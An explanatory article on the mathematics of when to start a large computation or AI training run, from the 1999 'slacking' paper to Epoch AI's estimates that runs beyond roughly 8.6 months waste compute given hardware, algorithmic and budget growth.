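# When to start a large AI project: beginning early or waiting for more compute

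## The choice between starting now and waiting

A group with a fixed sum to spend on training a large AI model has to choose when to begin. Chips and the methods for using them improve every year, so the same money will buy more next year than it does today. A group that always waited for these gains would never train anything, because it could expect more gains the following year. There is usually a best time to start, which depends on how quickly chips and methods improve, what the group gives up by waiting, and what it wants the model for.

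The problem is older than today's AI industry. In December 1999, Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues at the University of Arizona's observatory asked when a team with a fixed budget and a long scientific calculation should delay buying its computer. They called the delay "slacking" in their paper, *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*. In *The longest training run* (2022), Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues asked a similar question about AI models for Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends.

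### Training runs and compute

Current AI models consist largely of parameters, numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. A training run is the continuous period of calculation in which a computer sets those numbers from data. For a language model, the data is mostly text. The software predicts the next fragment of a passage, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments. After the run, the developer can use the model to answer users, which is called inference.

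Compute is the amount of calculation an AI project takes. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication, or more loosely in chip-hours. According to Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025), one high-end graphics card running at full capacity for a year would perform about 1.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, while xAI's model Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10²⁶. That is some 420,000 card-years, which developers get through in months by running a great many chips side by side.

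The compute used in a run is the speed of the hardware multiplied by how long it runs. Waiting lets the same budget buy faster hardware, but if there is a deadline, it also leaves less time for the run.

Waiting can help because extra compute has so far generally produced more capable models. It lets a developer train a model with more parameters on more data, and Our World in Data stresses that parameters, data and compute have to grow together. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, gives rough, illustrative figures for the returns. He supposes that a model costing $1 million to train might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40%, and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in this example adds 20 percentage points, so a group that waits until its money buys twice as much compute would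 gain about six points, which it would have to weigh against the delay.

Progress on a particular skill can be less even. Language models were poor at adding three-digit numbers until they reached a certain size, and then they could do it easily. A group that needs one specific ability may therefore find that a little more compute either provides it or doesn't help at all. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) also points out that compute alone doesn't guarantee success, because large training runs are hard to engineer and need skilled people as well as chips.

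### What gets better in the meantime

The most straightforward gain from waiting is better hardware. Price-performance is how much calculation per second one dollar of hardware buys. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) measures it in inflation-adjusted dollars and counts only the purchase price of the chip, not electricity, cooling or buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49% more performance each year since 2023. But price-performance hardly moved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to a new generation of Nvidia chips. A group that waited through 2023 therefore gained very little. The trend is also not guaranteed to continue. Moore's law, in the form Gottbrath and colleagues used, holds that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. *Simulations*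 (2012), a critical essay on computer simulation in science, warns that this is an extrapolation which will fail at some point.

Methods also improve. This algorithmic progress reduces the compute needed to reach the same result. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives an example based on an estimated improvement of about threefold a year, in which a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Another measure of this progress is how much more capable a model the same compute will produce. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses both measures.

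Pilz and colleagues model how hardware and algorithms determine the performance a group gets for its money. Investing an amount i buys compute b = f_h(i), where f_h represents hardware price-performance. The finished model's performance is p = f_a(b), where f_a represents the efficiency of the algorithms, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Both functions rise over time, so the same i yields a higher p later. Together, these improvements cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

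Effective compute is a common shorthand for compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If this year's methods need half as much calculation as last year's for the same result, 10²⁵ FLOP today is worth 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP last year. The shorthand can mislead because the gain from a new method may depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports experiments in which most individual innovations brought small savings that stayed the same at every scale and together came to less than tenfold. Much of the measured progress came from changes that save more as compute grows, and its apparent speed depended heavily on which older algorithm the researchers used for comparison. So a university group with a modest budget probably gains less by waiting for better methods than the headline rates suggest.

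Finally, the budget may grow rather than stay fixed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A group that can expect anything like this growth has a strong reason to hold off on its biggest run. But while better chips reach every buyer who can get hold of them, even one that has been idle, larger budgets come mostly to developers who have shown results to investors and customers. Anthropic was releasing models throughout those years, and a group that spent them waiting could hardly have counted on the same growth.

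### What a group gives up

The most obvious disadvantage of waiting is lost running time. If the model has to be ready by a certain date, each month of delay leaves one less month to run the chips.

A model also brings in no money or attention until it is released. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $47 billion by May 2026, up from about $9 billion when the year began. In a market growing this fast, a product released six months late can miss a lot of revenue. Attention is harder to measure, but being first seems to help. The Chinese company DeepSeek drew an enormous public response when it released its R1 model in January 2025. Amodei suspects that one of the main reasons was that R1 was the first model to show users its written chain of reasoning. OpenAI had an earlier model of the same type but did not show users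 its chain of reasoning.

A group that waits for better hardware also delays what it would learn by starting. Amodei notes that AI companies own many more chips than their best-known models required, and that the rest go to research and sometimes to models that "needed more than one try to get right". Sevilla and colleagues cite the logbook that Meta's engineers kept while training a language model called OPT. The engineers could not keep the run going on a cluster of 128 machines for more than a day or two at a time, because they had to find and fix so many failures by hand. A group that waits will still face its own version of those failures. It can learn some lessons from what other groups publish, though the leading developers keep many of their methods private.

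### Growth rates and the e-folding time

To weigh gains against losses one needs a measure of how fast things improve. Improvement of this kind compounds, like interest, and the usual way to describe it is

H(t) = H₀ × e^(gt)

where H₀ is what a dollar buys today, H(t) is what it will buy after t years, e is about 2.72, and g is the growth rate, meaning the continuous yearly rate of improvement. To turn an ordinary percentage into g, take the natural logarithm of the yearly factor. For hardware that improves by 49% a year, g = ln 1.49 ≈ 0.40.

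The e-folding time, 1/g, is the time in which the improving quantity grows by a factor of about 2.72. With g = 0.40, it is 2.5 years. If a sum of money buys 100 units of computing speed now, it will buy about 149 units after one year, 222 after two, and roughly 270 after two and a half. The doubling time for the same growth is about 1.7 years. Doubling time is the more familiar measure, but the timing formulas use the e-folding time. Gottbrath and colleagues started from a doubling every 18 months, which gives an e-folding time of 26 months, the threshold in their answer.

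Growth rates can also be added. If methods improve threefold a year, their g is ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding the 0.40 for hardware gives 1.50, which means the effective compute that a dollar buys grows about 4.5-fold a year.

### Ordering, training and releasing

An AI developer has to decide when to order hardware, when to begin training, and when to release the result. People often speak of these as a single decision to "start" the project, but the reasons for waiting are different for each.

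AI developers have to commit to hardware before they can use it, sometimes years before, and this delay is called the lead time. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), it takes about two years to build a data center that draws a gigawatt, enough power for roughly a million American homes. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion plan in November 2025. As part of it, the company took five-year leases on Google's AI chips, and lenders agreed to release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrived, with some $24 billion going out by the summer of 2027. Once the parties signed, Anthropic could no longer wait for better price-performance on those machines, even though most of the training runs they will be used for had yet to be planned.

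A developer that already has its chips can still postpone a training run in the hope of better methods, but idle hardware loses value, which pushes the developer towards using it. The developer has less freedom once the run is under way. Sevilla and colleagues observe that it could in principle save a half-trained model and resume on newer machines, but the training recipe stays more or less as it was at the beginning.

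The time between the end of training and release varies. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in November and December 2024 and released it by the end of December. Anthropic took longer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By Amodei's account, it trained the model in roughly the first four months of 2024, and it released the model in June. A model begins to bring in revenue and public attention at release, which is also when rivals can start to study and copy it.

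The simple calculations by Gottbrath and colleagues, and the basic model by Sevilla and colleagues, assume that a team buys its computer and starts work on the same day. They also leave out anything that happens after the calculation finishes. These simplifications are reasonable for a research group buying a workstation, but they fit a company with a two-year lead time much less well.

### What the group is trying to achieve

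Even when the growth rates are settled and the decision is clearly specified, the best time to start depends on the aim. One aim is to finish a fixed task as soon as possible. The astronomers had this aim, since a simulation needs a fixed amount of calculation and extra computing power is no use once it is done. *Simulations* describes the problem as a race between a group that starts at once and a competitor that waits for a faster machine. Another aim is to have the best model by a set date. This task is open-ended, so the group wants as much effective compute as it can get before the deadline. Sevilla and colleagues solve this second problem, and one of their estimates for the length of a training run is about nine months.

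The best time to start can depend on whether a group wants to finish a fixed task as soon as possible or have the strongest model by a set date. Suppose that the effective compute a dollar buys quadruples every year, and that a group's task would take six months with what its money buys today. If the group starts now, it finishes in six months. If it waits a year, the work takes only six weeks but finishes 13.5 months from now, so it should start now. Suppose instead that the group, with the same money and the same rate of progress, wants the strongest model it can have two years from today. Starting now gives it 24 months of computation at today's rate. Waiting a year leaves 12 months at four times that rate, which is equivalent to 48 months at today's rate, so the group gets twice as much computation by waiting.

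AI companies look more like the group with the deadline than the group with the fixed task. Amodei argues that when training becomes cheaper, developers spend as much as before, or more, to train a better model.

A company also has to earn money, and earning the most is a third aim, with its own best time to start. In the example, the group that starts now has a product to sell from month six and could put the income towards a second, larger run. The group that waits may have a much better model after two years, but it will have had no sales from it until then. Which group earns more depends on how much customers will pay for the better model, how long it stays ahead, and what other developers release in the meantime, none of which can be worked out from g alone.

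## How long to wait when computers keep improving

The simplest case is a fixed job, a fixed budget and a single purchase. A research group has the money for one computer, or one batch of them, and a calculation that would take N months on hardware bought today. It can start now, or wait s months and buy something faster. Gottbrath and colleagues worked out how long to wait to finish the job soonest. Their paper is partly a joke, but the mathematics is correct, and people working on quite different problems have reached the same answer.

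### The 1999 derivation

If the speed available at a given price doubles every 18 months, a computer bought after s months is 2^(s/18) times as fast as one bought today. The job then takes N × 2^(−s/18) months, and the group finishes at

finish = s + N × 2^(−s/18)

The first term grows by a month for every month of waiting. The second shrinks, quickly at first and then more slowly, because each further doubling halves a job that is already shorter. The finish comes earliest at the point where one more moment of waiting costs exactly as much as it saves. To find that point, take the derivative with respect to s and set it to zero:

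1 − N × (ln 2 / 18) × 2^(−s/18) = 0

Now write t_c for 18/ln 2, the e-folding time of about 26 months. The condition becomes 2^(s/18) = N/t_c, so the group should wait until computers are N/t_c times as fast as today's. Taking logarithms gives the best wait:

s* = t_c × ln(N/t_c)

By then the job takes exactly t_c, or 26 months, instead of N months. Any job worth delaying therefore runs for 26 months, however long it would have taken if started immediately. The wait and the run together take t_c × [1 + ln(N/t_c)] months.

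Gottbrath and colleagues give the example of a job that would take 41.2 months on today's computer. Dividing by 26 gives 1.59, the logarithm of that is 0.46, and 0.46 × 26 is 12 months. After a year the group buys a computer 1.59 times as fast, runs it for 26 months and finishes in month 38. Had it started at once it would have finished about three months later. The same formula gives these results for other jobs:

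| Job on today's computer (months) | Best wait | Running time | Finish | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 26 | 0 | 26 | 26 | 0 |
| 41.2 | 12 | 26 | 38 | 3 |
| 60 | 22 | 26 | 48 | 12 |
| 120 | 40 | 26 | 66 | 54 |

Waiting saves little time on jobs just above the threshold but a great deal on very long ones. The exact start date is not critical. If the group with the 41.2-month job waits six months, or 18, it still finishes less than a month later than if it had started on the best possible date.

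A group can even wait well past the optimal time and still finish as early as if it had started immediately. The longest such wait, s, satisfies N = s/(1 − 2^(−s/18)), where N is the job's length on today's computers and both are in months. For a 40-month job, it is about two years. In the paper's example, one group spends those two years at the beach, then buys a computer and finishes at the same time as a group that started computing immediately.

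### Why short jobs should start at once

Each month of waiting gets the group a computer about 4% faster, which cuts the running time by about one twenty-sixth. For a 12-month job, a month of waiting therefore saves less than half a month. For the 41.2-month job, the first month of waiting saves about a month and a half. As the wait goes on, the job gets shorter, and so does the saving from each further month. Once the job is down to 26 months, another month of waiting saves only a month, so there is no reason to wait longer.

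For a job shorter than t_c, the formula gives a negative wait, meaning that the best time to start was in the past. Gottbrath and colleagues do not pursue this case because it would require "anti-slack". A group that starts such a job later, on a better computer bought with the same money, cannot finish before a group that started earlier.

According to the paper, a group with money to spend now should take on nothing that would run for more than 26 months on the computers it can buy now, and it gets the most out of steadily improving hardware by picking problems close to that limit. The amount of work that fits within this time limit doubles every year and a half as the hardware improves.

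### The same number from a deadline

A group that wants as much computation as possible by a fixed date has a different aim, but its best run has the same length. Suppose it starts at time S and must stop at time T. With speed growing at rate g, the work it gets done is proportional to

W = e^(gS) × (T − S)

A project that starts at time S and must end by time T can do an amount of computation proportional to e^(gS) × (T − S), where g is the rate at which hardware improves. The first factor is the speed of the hardware the project buys, and the second is the time left to use it. The derivative with respect to S is e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1], which is zero when T − S = 1/g, so the project does the most computation if it starts 1/g before the deadline. Sevilla and colleagues start their analysis of AI training runs from this result. At the 1999 rate of improvement, 1/g is again 26 months.

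The two answers agree because a solution to one problem is always a solution to the other. A group with a deadline 60 months away gets the most done by waiting 34 months and computing for 26, which gives it as much work as today's computer would do in 96 months. By the formula for s*, a group that has a 96-month job and wants to finish as early as possible should also wait 34 months, and it will finish in month 60. If there were a quicker way to do that job, the group with the deadline could use it too, and would have time left to do more than 96 months' worth of work.

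The two aims lead to different decisions only when the job is shorter than 1/g or the deadline is further off than the job requires. With the earlier example's fourfold yearly growth, 1/g is 8.7 months, so the group with the six-month task had to start at once. The group with a deadline two years away should wait a little over 15 months. It then gets the equivalent of 51 months of computing at today's rate, slightly more than the 48 it would get by waiting a year. If g also includes better algorithms and growing budgets, the best run is even shorter.

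### Overtaking a rival

The race in *Simulations*, by the chemist Daan Frenkel, is over problems that are "tantalisingly close" to what current computers can solve, where it is tempting to launch a huge simulation to get there before anyone else. He considers that a valid reason to compute. But if the job would take τ years on the best computer available now, and a rival waits t years for a better one, the first group wins only if

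τ ≤ t + τ × e^(−t/2.17)

The 2.17 is the e-folding time in years, or 26 months again. If τ is below 2.17 years, the group that starts first wins whatever the rival does. Above that, a rival who starts at the right time finishes first. For a five-year job, the rival's best wait is about 1.8 years, and it finishes four years after the first group starts, a year ahead. The rival could wait more than four years and still win. Frenkel concludes that it is not useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. But he assumes that only one group can choose when to start. If both can wait, each has to guess what the other will do, which requires a theory of racing.

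Frenkel stresses that the limit applies to elapsed time, not processor-years. A group need not wait to start a job of a thousand processor-years if it can afford enough processors to finish in a few months.

A cryptographic puzzle set at MIT in 1999 led to something close to a real race of this kind. The solver had to square a number about 80 trillion times. Each squaring needed the result of the one before, so extra processors working in parallel didn't help (Rivest 2019, *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*). In his talk *Comments and observations about timelocks and verifiable delay functions*, Rivest recalled an estimate that a 1999 computer could do 3,000 squarings a second. At that speed, the job would have taken about 850 years, but he expected faster computers to reduce it to 35 years.

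Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught Belgian programmer, solved MIT's cryptographic puzzle in April 2019 after computing for three years and three months on an ordinary PC processor. Less than four weeks later, a team led by Simon Peffers solved it too, after two months of computing. The team used a programmable chip and a new squaring algorithm, according to MIT CSAIL's *Programmers solve MIT's 20-year-old cryptographic puzzle*. If the team had started a month earlier, it would have finished before Fabrot.

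Fabrot's timing was nevertheless about right for the trend up to then. His PC did roughly 780,000 squarings a second, about 260 times Rivest's estimate for 1999. Over the nearly 17 years before he started, that increase implies an e-folding time of about three years, close to the length of his run. The comparison is rough because part of the gain came from better software. The Peffers team nearly beat him with a method about 20 times as fast as his, a sudden jump far larger than the gain that three more years on the old trend would have brought.

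### Kennedy's wait calculation

Travellers to another star have the same problem, with distance in place of work and ship speed in place of computer speed. Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, used the name "wait calculation" for finding the departure date that gives the earliest arrival. Centauri Dreams, a site about interstellar flight, describes his example, a voyage of six light years to Barnard's Star that would take 12,000 years at 150 kilometres per second. If the attainable speed doubles every 100 years, the e-folding time is 144 years, and the formula from 1999 gives a best wait of 144 × ln(12,000/144), or about 638 years. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's own answer, which is to leave in about 635 years and travel for 145.

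Kennedy argued against endless delay. In the "incentive trap", a civilisation never sets out because each generation expects a later, faster ship to overtake its own. Since there is a best departure date, waiting beyond it for fear of being overtaken is irrational.

The date depends heavily on the growth rate. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (Heller, 2017) compared the first steam locomotive of 1804 with the Voyager 1 space probe and found that top speeds had doubled about every 15 years. At that rate, speed grows by a factor of e every 22 years, and Kennedy's travellers would need to wait only about 137 years instead of 635. Heller does not claim that the trend will continue, and it cannot continue forever because nothing can exceed the speed of light.

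### Second thoughts after building a cluster

Travis Metcalfe, a doctoral student in astronomy at the University of Texas, faced the choice in practice. His project required hundreds of thousands of computer models of pulsating white dwarf stars, each of which took a PC about a minute. Beginning in 1998, he and his colleagues built a cluster of 64 stripped-down PCs for around $25,000 that ran about 60 times as fast as a single one. One type of fit needed 2.5 million models, which would take nearly five years on one PC but about a month on the cluster.

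By the time Metcalfe (2001) looked back on the project in *Computational Asteroseismology*, processor speeds had quadrupled, so 16 new processors could have matched his original 64. Citing the 1999 calculation, he reports that his work fell below the 26-month threshold, so he was better off than if he had waited a year to start. But he regretted some of his hardware choices. For a few hundred dollars more, he could have bought circuit boards that accepted faster processors, and later nearly tripled the cluster's speed for the price of the processors alone. The cheap power supplies in the first 32 machines were still failing at a rate of about one every two months, while the better ones in the other 32 had never needed replacing. He would also have preferred fewer machines, to have less to repair. He writes that if he did it again, he would estimate a budget in time as well as in dollars.

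The formula leaves out this labour and assumes that a computer runs without attention from the day the group buys it. For a job near the threshold, a few weeks of repairs could matter as much as the starting date.

### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that a group buys only once does not hold for upgradable boards like Metcalfe's. If a group could always move its job to the newest computer at no cost, it would never have a reason to wait. The 41.2-month job, started immediately, would then finish in under 25 months. Rivest's 35-year estimate for the MIT puzzle likewise assumed a new computer every year, according to an MIT News summary of a Boston Globe report. But replacements cost money, and Sevilla and colleagues point out that a group with a fixed budget gains nothing by spreading out its purchases, because each dollar does the most good on the single best date. Upgrades help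 mainly when most of the old equipment can stay in use, as in Metcalfe's case.

The formula also leaves out the value of any results produced before the job is done. In the 41.2-month example, the group that starts at once has completed 29% of the work before the other group buys its computer. It stays ahead until month 32 but finishes three months later than the other group. That early lead is worthless if the calculation produces nothing until its last step, like the MIT puzzle, but many projects produce something useful along the way. Metcalfe's cluster first fitted three properties of a star, then five, and the remaining mismatch with the observations led him to try a different method on the same machines. Had he bought the machines later, each calculation would have run faster, but he would have found out later what to try next. The 1999 calculation also assigns no value to a computer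 after its one job is over, whereas Metcalfe used his for the next problem.

Computers also improve in steps rather than smoothly. Suppose that speed doubles every 18 months in a single step, and that the last step has just happened. A group that follows the formula and waits a year gets a computer no faster than today's, so it finishes in month 53 instead of month 41. If it waits for the next step, it finishes before month 39. Sevilla and colleagues expect such steps to change the best length of a run by a few months at most and to leave their main conclusions intact. That seems reasonable for a group that knows roughly when the next generation of hardware will arrive.

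A processor's speed depends on what it is running. The newer half of Metcalfe's cluster was almost twice as fast as the older half on the benchmark he thought closest to his own code, but about a fifth slower on another.

Overestimating how fast computers improve can erase the gain from waiting. If speed doubles every 24 months instead of every 18, waiting a year in the 41.2-month example saves almost no time. If it doubles every 30 months, the group finishes two months later than if it had started at once.

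Finally, the formula assumes that computers will improve whether or not anyone buys them now. A commenter on Centauri Dreams objected that if every buyer waited until next year, the sales that pay for better hardware would collapse and progress would stop. A single astronomy department buys too little to affect the computer industry, but a company that buys a large share of the world's AI chips has to consider its own effect, because its orders help pay for the next generation. The same commenter also described running a year-long computation on a $100,000 machine in 1982. It would later have taken under two hours on a $400 home computer, but the commenter learned a good deal from writing and testing the code.

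## The best length for an AI training run

The astronomers of 1999 had only faster computers to wait for. An AI developer can also expect better training methods and, if investors stay interested, a bigger budget. Sevilla and colleagues work out how each of these affects the best length for a training run. They assume the developer has a fixed deadline, so the best run lasts 1/g, and the hard part is deciding which growth rates to include in g.

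### Hardware alone

In 2022, Epoch AI estimated that the price-performance of graphics processors, the chips used for most AI training, was doubling every 2.46 years. That gives a hardware growth rate g_H of ln 2/2.46, or 0.281 per year, so the best length for a training run is 1/0.281, or about 3.6 years.

Sevilla and colleagues illustrate this with a developer that has $1 billion and a deadline in 2030. In 2022, a dollar bought enough hardware for about 63 billion operations per second. If the developer spent everything at the start of 2022 and ran the chips at full speed for eight years, it would get about 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If it waited until the middle of 2026, it would get about 2.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 55% more, even though the chips would run for less than half as long.

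Real training runs last months, not years, so the rate of hardware improvement cannot be the only thing that limits them.

### Better methods and bigger budgets

A developer largely settles its methods at the start of a training run, so a long run may finish with outdated methods. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe for getting the most out of a given amount of compute, and two years later Hoffmann and colleagues published a better one. A developer that began a three-year run in 2020 would have spent the last part of it using the older recipe, knowing that it wasted compute.

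Sevilla and colleagues estimate the growth rate for algorithms, g_S, from a measurement by Hernandez and Brown, who found that the compute needed for the same result had fallen 44-fold in seven years. This makes g_S equal to (ln 44)/7, or 0.541. Adding the 0.281 for hardware gives 0.822, so the best length falls to 1/0.822, or about 1.2 years. This is the basis for the article's headline claim that large training runs are likely to last less than 14 to 15 months. The 44-fold figure comes from image recognition, and Sevilla and colleagues suspect that some methods have improved faster, which would make the best length even shorter.

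Budgets have grown faster than hardware or algorithms have improved. The compute in the largest training runs was doubling about every six months, a growth rate of 1.31 per year. Better hardware accounts for 0.281 of that, and Sevilla and colleagues attribute the remaining 1.03 to spending, which grew 2.8-fold each year. If a developer expects its own budget to grow this fast and will buy all its chips at once, its best training run lasts only 1/1.31 years, or 9.1 months. If algorithms also improve, the total growth rate is 1.85 and the best run lasts 6.5 months.

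Part of the growth in compute came from longer runs, though, rather than more spending. Sevilla and colleagues judged this effect small. In 2025, Epoch AI put it at about a third of the growth since 2018. Reducing the 1.31 by a third would lengthen the 9.1 months to nearly 14 and the 6.5 months to about 8.5.

### Adding chips during the run

The figures of 9.1 and 6.5 months assume that the developer buys all its chips on the day the run begins. If it starts early, it has to use a small cluster for the whole run, even if its budget triples before the end. But a developer that can add chips as money comes in has no reason to wait for a bigger budget.

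Suppose a developer has $100 million now, will receive another $180 million in a year, and must finish in two years. Chips improve by about 32% a year, the 2022 rate. Count one unit of computing as a million dollars' worth of today's chips running for a year. If the developer can buy only once, starting now gives it 200 units. Waiting a year gives it $280 million of better chips for one year, or 371 units, so it should wait. If it can add chips later, starting now gives it 438 units, 200 from the first payment and 238 from the second. The second payment buys the same chips on the same day whether or not the run has begun, so waiting only leaves the first $100 million unused for a year.

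In the general version, the available money I(t) grows smoothly at a rate g_I. A developer that starts at time S, spends what it has, and then spends new money as it arrives will by the deadline T have done this much computation:

F = H(S) × I(S) × (T − S) + ∫ H(u) × I′(u) × (T − u) du, with u running from S to T

H is hardware price-performance, as before, and I′(u) is the rate at which new money comes in at time u. The first term is the work of the original chips. The integral adds up the work of all the later ones, each of which runs from its purchase until the deadline. Setting the derivative with respect to S to zero gives

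(g_H + g_I) × (T − S) − 1 − g_I × (T − S) = 0

The budget's growth rate cancels out. It appears once as a gain, because a later start means a larger first purchase, and once as an equal loss, because the developer would have spent that money on chips anyway. The best length is therefore T − S = 1/g_H, or 3.6 years, the same as for hardware alone.

Until May 2026 the article had no figure for a developer that adds chips and also benefits from better algorithms. Sevilla and colleagues then added one, which Sebastian DeLorenzo had worked out. It assumes that new chips can join a run but new methods cannot, so the quality of the methods on the starting date, A(S), multiplies all the computation that follows. The best length L then satisfies

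(1 + g_S/(g_I + g_H)) × g_H × L + [g_S × g_I/(g_I + g_H)²] × (e^((g_I + g_H)L) − 1) = 1

No rearrangement gives L directly, but a computer can solve the equation numerically, and with the 2022 growth rates the answer is 10.2 months.

A 10.2-month run is longer than the 6.5 months for a developer that cannot add chips, because a developer that can add them has no reason to delay the start until it has more money. It is shorter than the 1.2 years for a developer with a fixed budget, because chips bought after the start do about 40% of the computation and all have to use the recipe from the first day. The faster the cluster grows, the more computation an outdated recipe wastes, so it is better to start a little later with an improved one.

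| What improves over time | Can chips join during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Makes no difference | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and algorithms | Makes no difference | 1.2 years |
| Hardware and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | No | 6.5 months |
| Hardware, algorithms and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |

The article's conclusion still contains a lower figure of about 2.5 months. That figure comes from an early version that mistakenly used 3.84 instead of 1.03 for the growth of budgets. Sevilla and colleagues corrected the calculation in June 2023.

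### The 2025 revision

In July 2025, Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI repeated the calculation for hardware and algorithms with newer data. They estimated that algorithms improve threefold a year, with a plausible range from twofold to sixfold, and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35-fold, with a range from 1.25 to 1.47. The best length is then

1/(ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 1/(1.10 + 0.30) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

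They give a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months to allow for uncertainty in both rates. If current trends continue, they expect training runs for the largest language models to reach the 8.6-month limit around 2027.

Algorithms now account for nearly four-fifths of the combined growth rate, so changing the rate for chips has little effect on the limit. Using Epoch AI's more recent figure of 49% a year for chips only lowers the limit to 8.0 months. The rate for algorithms matters much more and is harder to measure. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, who helped to write the original article, makes a best guess of tenfold a year, with anything from twofold to fiftyfold plausible. Tenfold would lower the limit to about 4.6 months.

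Emberson and Edelman left out rising budgets because they believe developers can, with some engineering effort, add newly bought chips during a run. They kept hardware progress in because a developer that buys chips today still gives up the chance to buy better ones later. This is reasonable, but it misses an effect that DeLorenzo's case showed a year later, which is that an outdated recipe wastes more compute as the cluster grows. With the 2025 rates for hardware and algorithms, and budgets still growing at the 2022 rate, DeLorenzo's equation gives about 6.6 months. If a developer's spending is rising that fast, 8.6 months is probably somewhat too long.

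### Changing methods during the run

All the cases with algorithmic progress assume that the developer cannot change its methods once the run has started. On the forum LessWrong, several commenters on the article by Sevilla and colleagues disagreed with this assumption. Developers routinely save partly trained models in case of a crash, and can resume from a saved copy with an improved method.

A developer that could adopt every new method the day it appeared, without losing any completed work, would still have a reason to start late, because its chips would date from the first day and its earliest weeks of training, which used the oldest methods, would contribute the least. The best length for its run is ln(1 + g_S/g_H)/g_S, or about 17 months at the 2025 rates, roughly double the 8.6 months for a developer that cannot change anything.

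Another commenter replied that such changes have drawbacks. A new generation of chips usually differs from the old one in memory, in the speed of the links between chips, and in the number formats it handles fastest. The best shape for a model depends on these features, so a model designed for the old chips will not make full use of the new ones. Changing the method halfway through can also do lasting damage that the developer doesn't notice.

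The commenter's most striking example is OpenAI Five, a system that OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2. OpenAI kept changing the system's design and settings during training, then trained a new version from scratch with the final design. The new version needed only 20% as much training to beat the original in 98% of games. This suggests that changing a system during training can waste a lot of compute. But OpenAI could not have started with the final design, because it worked that design out by training the original.

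How much progress a run can absorb depends on the kind of improvement. The commenter thought that a developer could keep updating a single model indefinitely if progress came mainly from better data and chips stayed much the same, but would have to discard its old models if, for instance, the field moved to radically simpler number formats. Ho argues in an essay for Epoch AI that better data accounts for a large part of recent progress, possibly most of it. If that's right, a developer can bring more of the yearly improvement into a run already under way, and the limit is between 8.6 and 17 months.

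### A job that would take two years today

The same growth rates also answer the question that Gottbrath and colleagues asked, of when to start a fixed job in order to finish it soonest. Suppose a developer wants to train a model of a certain quality and the run would take 24 months with the chips its budget buys today and today's methods. At the 2025 rates, the e-folding time is 8.6 months, so the best wait is

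8.6 × ln(24/8.6) ≈ 8.8 months

If the developer waits about 8.8 months, the same money buys chips 1.25 times as fast, and better methods cut the computation needed by a factor of 2.24. Together, these make the training run 2.8 times as fast, so it takes 8.6 months instead of 24. Including the wait, the developer finishes after about 17.4 months, more than half a year earlier than if it had started at once.

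If only hardware improves, the developer should not wait. Hardware improving 1.35-fold a year has an e-folding time of 40 months, and a 24-month job is well below that. If methods stopped improving and the developer still waited 8.8 months, it would finish in month 28, four months later than if it had started immediately. If methods doubled in efficiency each year instead of tripling, the developer would still finish sooner by waiting 8.8 months than by starting immediately, in the middle of month 21.

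Small errors in the starting date matter little, because the developer finishes just before month 18 whether it waits 6 months or 12. Even if it waited 22 months, it would finish at about the same time as if it had started today, although it would have to complete the whole run in under two months.

A developer that already owns its chips has less to gain, because waiting improves only its methods. Its e-folding time is 1/ln 3 years, or 10.9 months. For the same 24-month job, it should wait 8.6 months and would finish after 19.5 months in total. Its chips would sit idle during the wait unless it had other work for them.

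### Why the answer is an upper limit

The calculation shows that runs longer than 8.6 months are wasteful, but it doesn't show that a developer should aim for a run of that length.

A developer that plans to start an 18-month run today could instead wait 9.4 months and then train for 8.6. It would release its model on the same day and spend the same money, but use 43% more effective compute. Waiting is therefore at least as good for quality, cost and release date. A developer can similarly improve on any run longer than 8.6 months by starting later.

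For shorter runs, there is no such improvement. A developer that needs a model in four months gets the most effective compute by starting now and training for all four, because if it waited a month, it would lose more running time than better chips and methods could make up for. A developer that can choose its release date has to decide how much an earlier release is worth. If it starts today, extending the run from 6 months to 8.6 adds 43% to the compute in the model. By Amodei's illustrative figures, that improves performance on coding tasks by about three percentage points, and many companies would rather release at month 6 than wait another two and a half months for that gain.

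Sevilla and colleagues give further reasons to expect that the best run is shorter than they estimate. People who are unsure about the future usually avoid tying up money in long projects, and a training run is one. Breakdowns like those recorded in Meta's OPT logbook also make very long runs hard to complete. Finally, developers that rent their chips have an incentive to use more of them for a shorter time.

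Upgrades during a training run weaken the limit on its length, so the limit is firmest for a developer that buys its own chips and keeps the same methods throughout.

### Do developers have deadlines?

The model assumes a fixed deadline, but Sevilla and colleagues point out that researchers often don't have one and are happy to wait longer for a better result.

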